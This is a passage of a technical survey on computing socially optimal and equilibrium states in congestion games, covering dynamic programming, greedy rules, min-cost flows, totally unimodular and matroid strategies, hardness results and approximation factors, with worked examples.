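Let T(h, b) be the lowest total delay of b agents on the first h resources. On one resource there is no choice, so T(1, b) = b·d₁(b). For more resources, suppose that a of the b agents use resource h. They contribute a·d_h(a) to the total delay, whatever the others do. The remaining b − a agents should be on the earlier resources in the cheapest possible way, which costs T(h − 1, b − a). Trying every value of a gives

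T(h, b) = min over a from 0 to b of [ T(h − 1, b − a) + a·d_h(a) ]

and T(k, n) is the optimal social cost.

An entry for b agents takes b + 1 trials, so a full row takes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2. The k − 1 rows after the first take about kn²/2 trials in total. For 100 agents and 20 resources, the total is 97,869, compared with 8 × 10^11 for the shortened version of the best-equilibrium table.

The recurrence also applies outside games. *Discrete Effort Distribution via Regret-enabled Greedy Algorithm* (Cao, Zhu and Jin, 2025) gives the same one for dividing units of effort among projects to maximise revenue, and describes it as the classical approach.

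The three-agent game from the previous section, in which altruists can get stuck at a social cost of 108, is small enough to work by hand. Resource 1 has delays 16, 32 and 36, so its total delay with zero to three users is 0, 16, 64 or 108. Resource 2 always has delay 45, so its totals are 0, 45, 90 and 135.

| Agents placed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resource 1 only | 0 | 16 | 64 | 108 |
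| Resources 1 and 2 | 0 | 16 | 61 | 106 |

For two agents with both resources available, the candidate costs are 64 + 0 = 64, 16 + 45 = 61 and 0 + 90 = 90, so the minimum is 61. For three agents, they are 108 + 0 = 108, 64 + 45 = 109, 16 + 90 = 106 and 0 + 135 = 135. The minimum is 106, with one agent on resource 1 and two on resource 2. Altruists get stuck at 108 because moving one agent raises the cost to 109, but dynamic programming compares all four totals and finds 106.

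### When a greedy choice is enough

If every delay is weakly convex, even the plain dynamic programming table is unnecessary. It is enough to take the n smallest marginal delays across all the resources, breaking ties on the same resource in favor of the lower load.

By the telescoping identity, the social cost of any state is the sum of n marginal delays, so no state can have a social cost below the sum of the n smallest. Under weak convexity, the marginal delays on a resource never fall, so a selection of the n smallest that includes the third one on a resource also includes the first two. The number selected from each resource can therefore serve as its load, which gives a state with exactly this minimum social cost.

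An equivalent procedure places the agents one at a time, each on the resource where it adds least to the total delay. *Resource Allocation Based on Past Incident Patterns* (van Lieshout, 2026) traces this method for distributing units among activities with convex costs back to Gross in 1956, and adapts it to assign fire engines to stations.

A similar greedy rule finds an equilibrium for selfish agents. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) considers symmetric singleton games in which delays never fall as load increases. If the agents arrive one by one and each takes the resource with the lowest delay at that moment, they reach an equilibrium, and every equilibrium of such a game minimises the potential. Replacing delays with marginal delays gives the greedy rule for the optimum.

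Without weak convexity, the two forms of the greedy rule are no longer equivalent. In the three-agent game, no state matches the three smallest marginal delays, but placing the agents one at a time still reaches the optimum. The first agent adds 16 on resource 1, and the next two go to resource 2, where each adds 45 instead of the 48 it would add on resource 1.

That success depends on the numbers. If the delay on resource 2 is 47 instead of 45, the agents make the same choices, because 47 is still less than 48, and the total is 16 + 47 + 47 = 110. The optimum is to put all three on resource 1, for a total of 108. The greedy rule misses it because a second user of resource 1 would add 48, so the rule never gets to the third, who would add only 44. The plain table finds the optimum because its four candidates are 108, 111, 110 and 141.

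Cao and colleagues fix the greedy rule by letting it undo earlier decisions. To add an agent, their algorithm may withdraw some agents and then place one more than it withdrew. In the modified game, the best state for two agents has one on each resource. To add a third, the algorithm can withdraw the agent from resource 2 and place two on resource 1, which gives the optimum. If no resource can hold more than a fixed number of agents, the algorithm takes on the order of k log k steps for k resources. The number of exchanges it must consider grows quickly with that limit, from 2 when a resource can hold two agents to 27 when it can hold five.

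### Adding a resource in fewer steps

Each new row of the plain table combines the previous row with the total delays of the new resource. For every possible number of agents, the new row records the lowest total delay over all ways to split them between the earlier resources and the new one. This operation is called a (min,+)-convolution, and computing it directly takes about n² steps.

Zhou (2026) notes in *On the Structure of (min,+) Convolution* that combining two lists takes only O(n) steps if one of them is convex, meaning that its successive differences never fall. The successive differences of x·d(x) are the marginal delays, so this condition is the same as weak convexity. If only a few resources in a game violate it, only those few need n² steps each.

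There is also a shortcut for delays that never fall but aren't weakly convex, provided they are whole numbers no larger than D. Both lists are then non-decreasing and contain no number above nD. *Barely Monotone (min,+)-Convolution in Truly Subquadratic Time* (Hajiaghayi, Mittal and Seddighin, 2026) cites a method by Bringmann, Dürr and Polak for such lists. It adds a resource in roughly n^1.5·√D expected steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is an improvement when D is well below n.

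In August 2026, Zhou still described it as an open question whether any algorithm could lower the exponent below 2 for arbitrary lists. In October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) showed in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* that one can for whole numbers of polynomial size, using an algorithm discovered by Anthropic's AI model Claude. They compute the matrix version of the operation in O(n^2.9995) steps, and a known reduction turns this into about n^1.99975 steps for lists. Even for a million agents, the change in exponent alone would save only about a third of one percent.

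### Agents who are not interchangeable

All these tables record how many agents remain, not which ones, so they work only if the agents are interchangeable. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, in *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Action Graph Games*, also build equilibria from those of smaller games. Their games are more general because an action's payoff can depend on how many agents choose related actions. They still guarantee polynomial time only for symmetric games in which the pattern of dependence is close to a tree.

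Differences between agents can make equilibrium questions hard even with very few resources. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that when agents have different weights, it is NP-complete to decide whether an equilibrium exists on three identical links with one altruist. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is also NP-complete for unweighted egoists and altruists who have different resources to choose from.

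The plain table works for the social optimum when there are only a few kinds of agent. If the agents fall into g groups, each with its own list of permitted resources, the table can count the agents of each group separately, in at most about k(n + 1)^(2g) steps. If every agent has a different list, each group has one member, so the table must record exactly which agents have been placed, and each row can have 2^n entries.

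## Networks, spanning trees and other structured choices: find the loads, then split them

Tables that count agents become too large when a strategy contains many resources or when every agent has its own list of options. If delays are weakly convex, another method finds the social optimum in many of these games. It first chooses the load of each resource, then splits those loads into one strategy per agent.

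The social cost depends only on the loads, so every valid split of the best loads is a social optimum. Weak convexity makes the best loads easy to find. Whether they can be split depends on the structure of the strategies.

### Buying an arc one unit at a time

When all n agents in a network game share one origin and one destination, the social optimum can be found by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, for which there are many fast algorithms. Each arc, or one-way link, is replaced with n parallel copies that can each carry one agent, and the k-th copy's cost is the arc's k-th marginal delay. Meyers and Schulz prove that a minimum-cost flow of n units from the origin to the destination gives the social optimum.

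The proof uses two facts. First, a minimum-cost flow problem with whole-number capacities always has an optimal solution in whole units, so no agent has to split between routes. Second, under weak convexity, later copies of an arc never cost less than earlier ones, so some minimum-cost flow fills them in order. The costs of the first x copies then telescope to x·d(x), which is the arc's contribution to the social cost when it carries x units.

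Without weak convexity, the marginal delays of the copies a flow uses can add up to the wrong total, because the flow could use a later copy with a small marginal delay and skip the earlier one with a larger marginal delay. This is also why picking the smallest marginal delays failed in the three-agent game where altruists got stuck at 108.

*Computation and efficiency of potential function minimizers of combinatorial congestion games* (Kleer and Schäfer, 2020) traces the use of parallel copies to early work on network flows by Dantzig and by Ford and Fulkerson. This method avoids listing the routes. For a hundred agents on the chain of thirty stages with two roads each, the flow problem has only 6,000 copies.

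### Four agents in a small network

Four agents travel from s to t through a network with two intermediate junctions, u and w. Arcs s–u and w–t have delay x, where x is the load, arcs s–w and u–t have delay 6 at any load, and arc u–w has delay 0. The routes are s–u–t, s–w–t and the middle route, s–u–w–t.

The marginal delays on s–u and w–t are 1, 3, 5 and 7. A standard algorithm for minimum-cost flow adds one unit at a time by the cheapest available route:

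| Unit | Cheapest way to add it | Added cost | Social cost so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | s–u–w–t | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | s–u–w–t | 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 | 8 |
| 3 | s–u–w–t | 5 + 0 + 5 = 10 | 18 |
| 4 | Add s–w and u–t, and take one unit off u–w | 6 − 0 + 6 = 12 | 30 |

A fourth agent on the middle route would add 7 + 7 = 14 to the social cost, and one on either outer route would add 7 + 6 = 13. The algorithm finds a smaller increase by rerouting an earlier agent. The new agent takes s–w and then replaces the earlier agent on w–t. The earlier agent now goes directly from u to t instead of through w. Only s–w and u–t gain load, so the social cost rises by 12.

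With parallel roads, placing each agent on the road that adds least to the total was enough, without any rerouting. In a network, a good choice of routes for the first three agents can get in the way of the fourth. Without rerouting, the total in this example would have been 31.

The final loads are 3 on s–u and w–t, 1 on s–w and u–t, and 2 on u–w, for a social cost of 9 + 9 + 6 + 6 + 0 = 30. To check that this is optimal, suppose a agents take s–u–t and b take s–w–t. Then s–u has load 4 − b and w–t has load 4 − a, so the social cost is

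(4 − a)² + 6a + (4 − b)² + 6b = 30 + (a − 1)² + (b − 1)²

This is smallest when one agent takes each outer route and the other two take the middle one.

Selfish agents all take the middle route. An agent on s–u–t has a delay of 6 on its last arc and could reduce this to at most 4 by going through w, and the same holds on the other side. When all four agents take the middle route, each has a delay of 8, and switching routes would raise it to 10. The only equilibrium therefore has a total delay of 32. The same flow algorithm finds it when the original delays are used as arc weights.

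When the algorithm adds a unit, it needs to consider at most two copies of each arc: the lowest-cost unused copy, which the new unit might take, and the highest-cost used copy, which rerouting might free. Finding the optimum for n agents therefore takes n searches for a lowest-cost route in a network with at most twice as many arcs as the original.

### From arc loads to routes

Splitting a flow into routes is simple. We walk from the origin along arcs that still have load until we reach the destination, assign that route to an agent, and subtract it from the loads. The walk can't get stuck, because as many units leave each junction in between as arrive there. It may contain cycles, but Kleer and Schäfer remark that we can always remove them at the end. With non-negative, weakly convex delays, removing a cycle never raises the social cost.

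In the example only one split is possible, because whoever takes s–w has to continue on w–t. Other networks allow more than one. Suppose two agents pass through two stages, and each stage has a narrow road with delay 1 for one user and 3 each for two, and a wide road with delay 3 at any load. The optimum puts one agent on each road at each stage. One split gives the same agent the narrow road twice, for individual delays of 2 and 6. Another has the agents swap roads after the first stage, for delays of 4 and 4. The social cost is 8 either way, so a planner who cares about fairness can choose the even split without increasing it.

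Meyers and Schulz extend the method to agents who share an origin but have different destinations. The flow problem then requires the number of units ending at each destination to equal the number of agents going there, and each agent gets a route to its own destination. For example, suppose two of the four agents above are going to w and two to t. The cheapest flow sends three units over s–u and one over s–w. All four units reach w and two continue to t, for a social cost of 9 + 6 + 4 = 19. The agent on s–w may be going to either w or t. Reversing every arc gives the same result for agents with different origins and one destination, such as commuters who live in different suburbs and work in the same business district.

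The split can fail if agents differ in both origin and destination. Suppose one agent must travel from a to b and another from c to d. The roads from a to d and from c to b have no delay, while the roads from a to b and from c to d are slow. The flow with the least total delay uses the two roads without delay. It sends one unit out of each origin and one into each destination, as required, but it takes each agent to the other's destination. The flow problem is no harder to solve than before, but its solution doesn't correspond to any state of the game. In general, finding the optimum in such networks is NP-hard even with weakly convex delays.

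### One shared route when delays fall

Unit copies also fail when a resource's delay falls as more agents share it. Suppose four agents can each take road P, with delay 4 at any load, or road Q, with delay 12/x for x users. The marginal delays on Q are 12, 0, 0 and 0. A flow would use the three copies of Q with marginal delay 0 and one copy of P, for an apparent total delay of 4. The actual total delay with one agent on P and three on Q is 16. The optimum is 12, with everyone on Q.

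For networks with one origin and one destination, Meyers and Schulz give an even simpler algorithm that applies whenever delays never rise with load. Suppose that, in any state, all agents switch to the route of an agent with the lowest delay. No arc on that route loses load, so the route's delay does not rise. Everyone's delay is then at most the lowest delay before the switch, so the social cost does not increase. Some optimum therefore has all n agents on one route. The algorithm finds such a route by setting the length of each arc to d(n), its delay when all n agents use it, and computing the shortest route.

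This argument needs neither weak convexity nor a split, and it also works when all agents choose from the same list of arbitrary strategies. The result is stable even if agents are selfish, because an agent that switched routes would lose the benefit of sharing on every new arc it joined, and the other route would be no shorter even if everyone used it.

### Totally unimodular constraints

Routes in a network are one example of strategies that linear constraints can describe. Write a strategy as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each resource it contains. In the four-agent network, a list of five numbers describes a route from s to t if it satisfies one equation per junction, with +1 for each arc that enters the junction and −1 for each arc that leaves:

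| Junction | s–u | s–w | u–w | u–t | w–t | Required sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| u | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

A matrix is totally unimodular if every square submatrix, formed by keeping some rows and the same number of columns, has determinant 0, 1 or −1. The matrix above has this property, as does the corresponding matrix of any directed network. Del Pia and colleagues show that the two-phase method works for every symmetric game in which delays are weakly convex and the strategies are the 0/1 solutions of a system Ax ≥ b, where A is totally unimodular and b consists of whole numbers.

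Linear programs are easy to solve, but their solutions can be fractional. Total unimodularity guarantees an optimal solution in whole numbers when the right-hand sides of the constraints are whole numbers. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, and each corner solves a square system of equations taken from the constraints. By Cramer's rule, the corner's coordinates are ratios of determinants. If the constraint matrix is totally unimodular, the denominator is 1 or −1, so the coordinates are whole numbers.

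To find the best loads, Del Pia and colleagues add up the constraints of all n agents. If each strategy satisfies Ax ≥ b, the loads z satisfy Az ≥ n·b. They then introduce a variable y_e,i for the i-th copy of each resource e, which equals 1 if at least i agents use the resource, and solve

minimize Σ over e and i of d'_e(i) · y_e,i
subject to A(y_1 + y_2 + … + y_n) ≥ n·b and 0 ≤ y_e,i ≤ 1

Here y_i is the list of all the i-th copies, so the load of a resource is the sum of its n variables. The constraint matrix consists of n copies of A side by side. It is still totally unimodular, because a square submatrix that uses the same column of A twice has determinant 0, and any other square submatrix is a submatrix of A, possibly with its columns reordered. The program therefore has an optimal solution in zeros and ones. As in the flow problem, weak convexity ensures that the first copies of a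 resource have the lowest costs.

The split takes out one strategy at a time, by a procedure that Del Pia and colleagues take from Baum and Trotter. With n agents left and loads z, it looks for a strategy x that meets three conditions:

- x uses only resources that have load left.
- x uses every resource whose load equals n, since otherwise the other n − 1 agents could not account for it.
- The remaining loads z − x satisfy the summed constraints for n − 1 agents.

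Dividing all the loads by n gives a fractional list that meets these conditions and Ax ≥ b, so the conditions are consistent. Together they form another totally unimodular system, so a whole-number solution also exists, and linear programming finds it. In the four-agent network, once one agent has taken s–u–t and another the middle route, w–t has load 2 and two agents are left, so both must use it.

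Both phases run in strongly polynomial time, meaning the number of arithmetic steps depends on the numbers of agents, resources and constraints but not on the size of the delays.

In one of the games that Del Pia and colleagues describe, taxi drivers choose shifts rather than routes. The resources are the week's 21 eight-hour shifts, three per day, and a driver earns less in a shift when more drivers work it. Each driver works at most one shift a day and at least five a week. Each of these constraints covers an unbroken run of shifts, which makes the constraint matrix totally unimodular. Earnings count as negative delays, so weak convexity means that each extra driver adds no more to a shift's total earnings than the one before. For n drivers, the linear program computes how many should work each shift, with at most n drivers on any day and at least 5n shifts worked over the week. Splitting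 these numbers then gives each driver a valid roster.

The method can fail without total unimodularity, as it does for some matchings, which are sets of edges that don't share an endpoint. It works for matchings if the graph is bipartite, meaning that its nodes form two groups and every edge joins the two groups. It fails for two agents on a triangle. Any two edges of a triangle meet, so each agent can use only one. The constraints for one agent allow at most one edge at each corner, so the summed constraints for two agents allow a total load of at most 2 at each corner. Loads of 1 on all three edges satisfy these constraints, but two agents with one edge each can't produce them. The triangle's 3 × 3 constraint matrix has determinant 2, so it isn't totally unimodular.

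The method also requires the agents to have the same set of strategies. The split fails for the two travelers with different origins and destinations, even though they have the same totally unimodular matrix and differ only in their right-hand sides b.

### Spanning trees and other matroids

In matroid games, the method works even if every agent has different options. A matroid is a finite set of elements, some of whose subsets count as independent, under three rules:

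- The empty set is independent.
- Every subset of an independent set is independent.
- If A and B are independent and A is larger, some element of A that isn't in B can join B without destroying its independence.

The largest independent sets are called bases, and the third rule implies that they all have the same size. In a connected graph, the sets of edges without a cycle form a matroid. Its bases are the spanning trees, which are the smallest sets of edges that connect all the nodes. In a matroid game, each agent's strategies are the bases of its own matroid. Singleton games are matroid games, because each agent chooses one resource from a list, which is a basis with one element.

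In *Finding Minimum Congestion Spanning Trees* (1999), Werneck, Setubal and da Conceição solved the problem for spanning trees of a single graph. They look for k trees with the lowest total weight when edges shared by several trees carry a penalty. Their exact algorithm takes time quadratic in k. They also tested two heuristics that take time linear in k. The heuristic solutions were within around 1% of the optimum for small k, and much closer for large k. According to Del Pia and colleagues, Ackermann and colleagues extended the exact algorithm to all matroid games with weakly convex delays.

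Del Pia and colleagues solve these games with their two-phase method. For any set U of resources, let r_i(U) be the largest number of resources in U that one strategy of agent i can contain. The agents' combined load on U can't exceed the sum of these numbers:

Σ over e in U of z_e ≤ Σ over agents i of r_i(U)

For the set of all resources, the two sides must be equal, because every agent uses a full basis. These limits are necessary, and in a matroid game they are also sufficient, so any whole-number loads that satisfy them all can be split into one basis per agent, even if the agents have different matroids.

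The greedy rule for parallel resources also finds the best loads here, if it skips any copy that would break a limit. For example, let two agents each choose a spanning tree of a triangle whose edges a, b and c have delays x, 2x and 5. Each tree has two edges, so the rule must select four copies. The marginal delays are 1 and 3 on a, 2 and 6 on b, and 5 and 5 on c. The rule selects the copies with marginal delays 1, 2, 3 and 5, for a social cost of 11. The resulting loads split into the trees {a, b} and {a, c}.

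With k resources there are about 2^k limits, too many to list. Kleer and Schäfer point out that an algorithm can instead search for the most violated limit, which takes polynomial time if it can quickly test whether a set is independent.

The method also solves the second game in which altruists got stuck, where agent 1 may use resource 1 or 2 and the other two agents may use resource 2 or 3. The greedy algorithm picks the copies with costs 4, 8 and 8. This puts one agent on each resource, and the total cost of 20 is optimal.

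Agents can escape from the stuck state, in which agent 1 is on resource 2 and the others share resource 3, by using a different kind of move. Kleer and Schäfer describe a local search for matroid games in which each step moves one unit of load from one resource to another, even if several agents have to switch. Here, agent 1 moves from resource 2 to resource 1, and agent 2 moves from resource 3 to resource 2. The load on resource 2 doesn't change. Resource 3 loses a user with a marginal delay of 12 and resource 1 gains one with a marginal delay of 8, so the social cost falls from 24 to 20. They prove that if delays never fall with load, a state that no such step can improve is a global minimum of the potential. With marginal delays in place of delays, the potential is the social cost. A shortest-path search finds these chains of moves, which an altruist misses because it considers only its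 own moves.

*Optimal matroid bases with intersection constraints* (2020) adds a private cost to each agent's delay in a matroid game. This cost depends on the basis the agent chooses, and could be, for example, a personal charge for each resource in the basis. The optimum can still be computed in strongly polynomial time if the shared delays are weakly convex and each private cost function is a valuated matroid, meaning it obeys a numerical version of the exchange rule.

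### What the two phases require in general

Kleer and Schäfer unify these cases with two conditions on the summed constraints, which cover symmetric totally unimodular games, networks with a common origin, and matroid games whose players have different options. Their theorems concern the state of least potential, but they note that the same results give the social optimum when delays are weakly convex.

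Their condition for finding the loads is box-total dual integrality. Every linear program has a dual, a companion program with one variable for each constraint and the same optimal value. A system of constraints is totally dual integral if, for every objective with whole-number coefficients and a finite optimum, the dual has an optimal solution in whole numbers. It is box-totally dual integral if this stays true after adding any lower and upper bounds on the variables. If the right-hand sides are also whole numbers, the feasible region has whole-number corners, and it still does after adding any whole-number bounds. The linear program with unit copies needs this property because each copy has a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Totally unimodular systems always satisfy the condition, and so do the limits on loads in matroid games.

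To split the loads, Kleer and Schäfer require the integer decomposition property, which says that any whole-number loads satisfying the summed constraints are the sum of one strategy per agent. Networks with different origins and destinations satisfy the condition for finding the loads but lack this property, and Kleer and Schäfer regard the property as the real limit of the approach. They know of no proof that it implies the condition for finding the loads, although most known examples satisfy both.

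The two conditions also cover some games in which each strategy must be a basis of two matroids at once. One example is a symmetric game in which each agent chooses an arborescence, as in broadcasting from a server. An arborescence is a set of arcs that leads from a fixed root to every other node by exactly one path. It must contain no cycle, even ignoring arc directions, and at most one of its arcs may enter any node. Each requirement defines a matroid. Edmonds' theorem on disjoint arborescences implies that the split exists, and an algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

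The integer decomposition property guarantees that a split exists, but not that an algorithm can find it quickly. Kleer and Schäfer know of no efficient procedure that works for every game with the property, so each class needs its own. But they show that Baum and Trotter's procedure works for symmetric games under a somewhat stronger condition, which ensures that each step has a whole-number solution.

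For strategies without such structure, splitting the loads can be NP-hard by itself. Meyers and Schulz construct symmetric games in which q agents choose from a common list of triples, each containing one resource from each of three groups of q resources. A resource has zero delay with one user, and its delay rises by 1 with each further user. The best conceivable loads therefore put one user on every resource, for a total delay of zero. Deciding whether the agents can achieve these loads with the listed triples is the three-dimensional matching problem, which is NP-complete.

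## When the optimum itself is hard

Outside the kinds of game covered so far, finding the social optimum is usually NP-hard.

### Which games have an exact algorithm

Meyers and Schulz classified network games by how the delays behave and by whether the agents share an origin and a destination. They did the same for games whose input lists every strategy. The table combines their results.

| Delay as the load grows | Network, same origin and destination | Network, same origin only | Network, different origins and destinations | Listed strategies, same for all | Listed strategies, different |
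| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly convex | Easy | Easy | No finite factor | No finite factor | No finite factor |
| Never falls | NP-hard | NP-hard | No finite factor | No finite factor | No finite factor |
| Marginal delay never rises | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard | Easy | NP-hard |
| Never rises | Easy | No finite factor | No finite factor | Easy | No finite factor |
| Rises and falls | No finite factor | No finite factor | No finite factor | No finite factor | No finite factor |

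"No finite factor" means that it is NP-hard even to tell whether the optimal social cost is zero. In a network where each agent has its own origin and destination and a link with x users has delay x − 1, the social cost is zero exactly when the agents' routes share no link. Deciding whether such routes exist is NP-complete, even for two agents. Allowing a fixed additive error as well doesn't help, because multiplying all the delays by a large enough number makes any such error negligible.

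The entries marked "NP-hard" rule out an exact algorithm but leave open how close an approximation can come. In one of them, agents split the fixed cost c of a link equally, so each of x users pays c/x. The link then adds c to the social cost however many agents use it. If all agents start from the same origin, finding the optimum means finding the cheapest set of links that connects that origin to every destination. This is the directed Steiner tree problem, which is NP-hard.

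Each entry describes the hardest games of its kind, and a particular game may be easier. The following checks, in order, settle most cases:

- If every agent chooses one resource from the same list, dynamic programming finds the optimum for any delays.
- If all agents have the same strategies and delays never rise, some optimum puts everyone on one strategy.
- If all delays are weakly convex, expect an exact algorithm when the best loads always split into one strategy per agent, as they do for routes from a common origin and for spanning trees.
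- Otherwise, expect NP-hardness unless the game is small in some respect. With listed strategies and a fixed number of agents, for example, trying every state takes polynomial time.

### Strategies with two or three resources

Weakly convex delays do not make the optimum easy to compute when strategies are arbitrary sets, unless those sets are very small. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* classifies the complexity of minimising the potential when delays never decrease. This problem is the same as finding the optimum under weakly convex delays, by the running-average translation.

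| Most resources in a strategy | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same strategies for all agents | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| Different strategies | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When agents share the same strategies and each strategy uses two resources, the algorithm builds a graph. For n agents, it creates n nodes for each resource, one for each possible user. If resources e and f form a strategy, an edge joins every node of e to every node of f. To compute the optimum, the algorithm weights the edge from the third node of e to the first node of f by the third marginal delay on e plus the first on f. It then finds a set of n edges that share no nodes and have the smallest total weight, and assigns each agent the strategy represented by one of these edges. This is a matching problem, which polynomial-time algorithms solve for any graph. With three resources per strategy, the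 corresponding problem is three-dimensional matching, which is NP-complete.

The hardness results in the table hold even for linear delays in the potential, which correspond to delays proportional to x + 1 in the social cost.

Differences between agents also make the optimum hard to compute in the bipartite graphs where the two-phase method worked. Del Pia and colleagues consider agents who each choose a matching from their own part of a bipartite graph. Finding the optimum is then NP-hard even with weakly convex delays.

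### Why a shared origin and destination is not enough

The social optimum becomes hard to compute in symmetric network games if delays rise with load but are not weakly convex. Meyers and Schulz prove this with links whose delay is 0 for one user and 1 for each user when there are two or more.

| Load | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delay per user | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total delay | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
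| Marginal delay | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The second user on a link adds 2 to the total delay, and each later user adds only 1. Once a link has two users, adding another agent there therefore increases the total delay less than putting a second user on another link. The optimum tends to concentrate the surplus agents on a few links, and choosing those links is a packing problem.

The proof starts from the 3-Partition problem. Given 3q whole numbers with sum qB, each between B/4 and B/2, the task is to decide whether they divide into q groups that each sum to B. (The bounds force each group to contain three numbers.) The corresponding network has qB + 3q² agents, who all travel from s to t through these layers:

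1. An arc leads from s to a node for each number. For the number z, up to z + q agents can use the arc without delay, and any more would cause a prohibitive delay.
2. From each number's node, q arcs lead to separate junctions, one for each group. These arcs have the delays in the table above.
3. From each junction, one arc leads directly to t, also with the delays in the table, and another leads without delay to the node of the junction's group.
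4. From each group's node, an arc to t takes up to B agents without delay, and any more would cause a prohibitive delay.

The arcs out of s have just enough room for all the agents, so the node for z receives exactly z + q of them. It has q outgoing arcs, and an arc has zero delay only if it has at most one user. The total delay is smallest, at z + 1, when q − 1 of the arcs have one agent each and the other z + 1 agents use the last arc. Adding this up over all the numbers gives a social cost of at least qB + 3q.

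A state can meet this bound only if there is no delay anywhere else. Each of the 3q² direct arcs from a junction to t must then carry one agent, and each group's node must pass on exactly B. The node for z therefore sends its z surplus agents to a single group, and the numbers assigned to each group sum to B. Conversely, any solution to 3-Partition gives a state that costs exactly qB + 3q. An algorithm that computes the optimum would therefore solve 3-Partition. The network needs an agent for every unit of the numbers, but it stays small enough because 3-Partition is NP-complete even when the numbers are small.

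For example, the numbers 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 divide into two groups that each sum to 15, so the optimum for the corresponding 42 agents costs 30 + 6 = 36. The numbers 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6 also total 30, but they are all even, so no group can sum to 15 and the optimum costs 37. It sends the surplus of 4, 4 and 6 to one group and the surplus of 4 and 6 to the other, and splits the last 6 into 1 and 5.

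### An easy equilibrium in the same network

Finding an equilibrium in these networks is easy. The delays never fall as load increases, so the flow algorithm with unit copies of each arc minimises the potential. The same algorithm fails for the social cost because the marginal delays are 0, 2, 1 and 1, which drop from 2 to 1.

In the example with the numbers 4, 4, 4, 6, 6 and 6, there are 12 arcs from number nodes to junctions. An arc with x ≥ 1 users contributes x − 1 to the potential. Since 42 agents have to cross these arcs, the potential is at least 42 − 12 = 30. Any state that uses all 12 arcs and causes no delay elsewhere reaches this minimum and is an equilibrium. In one such state, every number divides its surplus equally between the two groups, which gives each group 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 agents. The social cost of this state is 42.

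The optimum, at 37, also uses all 12 arcs and has a potential of 30, so it is an equilibrium too. Because the two equilibria have the same potential, an algorithm that minimises it will find one of them quickly, but which one is a matter of chance. The construction therefore also shows that finding the best equilibrium in a symmetric network game with non-decreasing delays is NP-hard.

### Very simple networks

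Brand and colleagues looked for network features that make the optimum tractable when agents have different origins and destinations and delays may be arbitrary. They found that a simple layout alone is not enough.

The first result concerns networks with only two hubs, where every link joins a hub to an origin or a destination. Suppose several depots send parcels to several destinations, with each parcel as an agent. The links from the depots to the first hub are free, but its link to each destination has limited capacity. The second hub has unlimited capacity, but the link to it from each depot has delay 1/x when x parcels use it, so a depot that uses this hub adds 1 to the social cost, however many parcels it sends there. The optimum therefore sends as many depots' complete shipments as possible through the first hub. Finding it is an NP-hard knapsack problem with a separate capacity limit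 for each destination.

The problem is also hard when capacities are small. Brand and colleagues define the capacity of a link as the largest load for which its delay is finite. They prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if every link has capacity 1 and the network has treewidth at most 15. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and it is small if removing a few junctions at a time is enough to break up the graph.

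The problem is also hard in networks without directed cycles, even with capacities of at most 3 and at most four links at each junction. The proof uses a logic puzzle in which each variable appears in three clauses, and exactly one of the three variables in each clause must be true. Each variable becomes an origin with three agents, one bound for each of its clauses. The agents can leave by a "true" link or a "false" link. Each of these links has delay 1 for one or two users but no delay for three, so in a zero-cost state all three agents leave by the same link. The links into each clause can carry at most one of its three agents from the true side and two from the false side, so exactly one of its variables is true. A zero-cost state exists if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so here too no finite approximation factor is possible unless P = NP.

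Brand and colleagues do find an exact algorithm for networks whose capacities and slim treecut width are both small. A network has small slim treecut width if cutting a few links at a time takes it apart in a tree-like way. Examples include trees with a few extra links, and networks that have small treewidth and few links at each junction.

The algorithm works through a tree of the network's junctions from the leaves to the root. For the part of the network below each junction, it records the lowest cost for every way that agents could enter and leave. Few links cross the boundary and each carries few agents, so there are few ways to consider. If capacity and width are fixed, the running time is polynomial in the size of the network, but it grows doubly exponentially with the width, so the algorithm is practical only for very small widths, if at all.

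Both conditions are necessary. Without a limit on capacity, the problem is NP-hard even on planar networks with no directed cycles, treewidth at most 3 and at most three links at each junction. These networks all have bounded slim treecut width. If the planner may leave some agents without a route, the problem is NP-hard even on trees where every link has capacity 1.

### How close an approximation can come

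For positive, weakly convex delays, *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* determines the best approximation factor that a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, unless P = NP. For a delay function d, the factor is

ρ = the largest value, over loads x = 1, 2, 3, …, of E[P·d(P)] / (x·d(x))

Here P is a Poisson-distributed random load with mean x, and E is the expected value. A Poisson load arises when many agents each use the resource independently with a small probability. The formula therefore compares the total delay when agents choose at random with the total delay when exactly x of them use the resource.

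For the delay x, the numerator is E[P²] = x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 1/x. It is largest at x = 1, where it equals 2. For the delay ax + b, the same calculation gives

ρ = 1 + a/(a + b)

This factor is 2 if b = 0 and falls towards 1 as the fixed part of the delay grows. For example, a road that takes 9 minutes plus 1 minute per user has a factor of 1.1.

For polynomial delays with non-negative coefficients and highest power p, the factor is the Bell number B(p + 1), which counts the ways to divide p + 1 objects into groups. When p = 1, the factor is B(2) = 2, because two objects can be either together or apart. This matches the direct calculation.

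| Highest power of x in the delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best factor for the social cost | 2 | 5 | 15 | 52 |

A factor of 52 is far too pessimistic for the fourth-power travel times that traffic models often use. In standard test networks, the coefficient of x⁴ is tiny compared with the travel time on an empty road, and the factor is close to 1.

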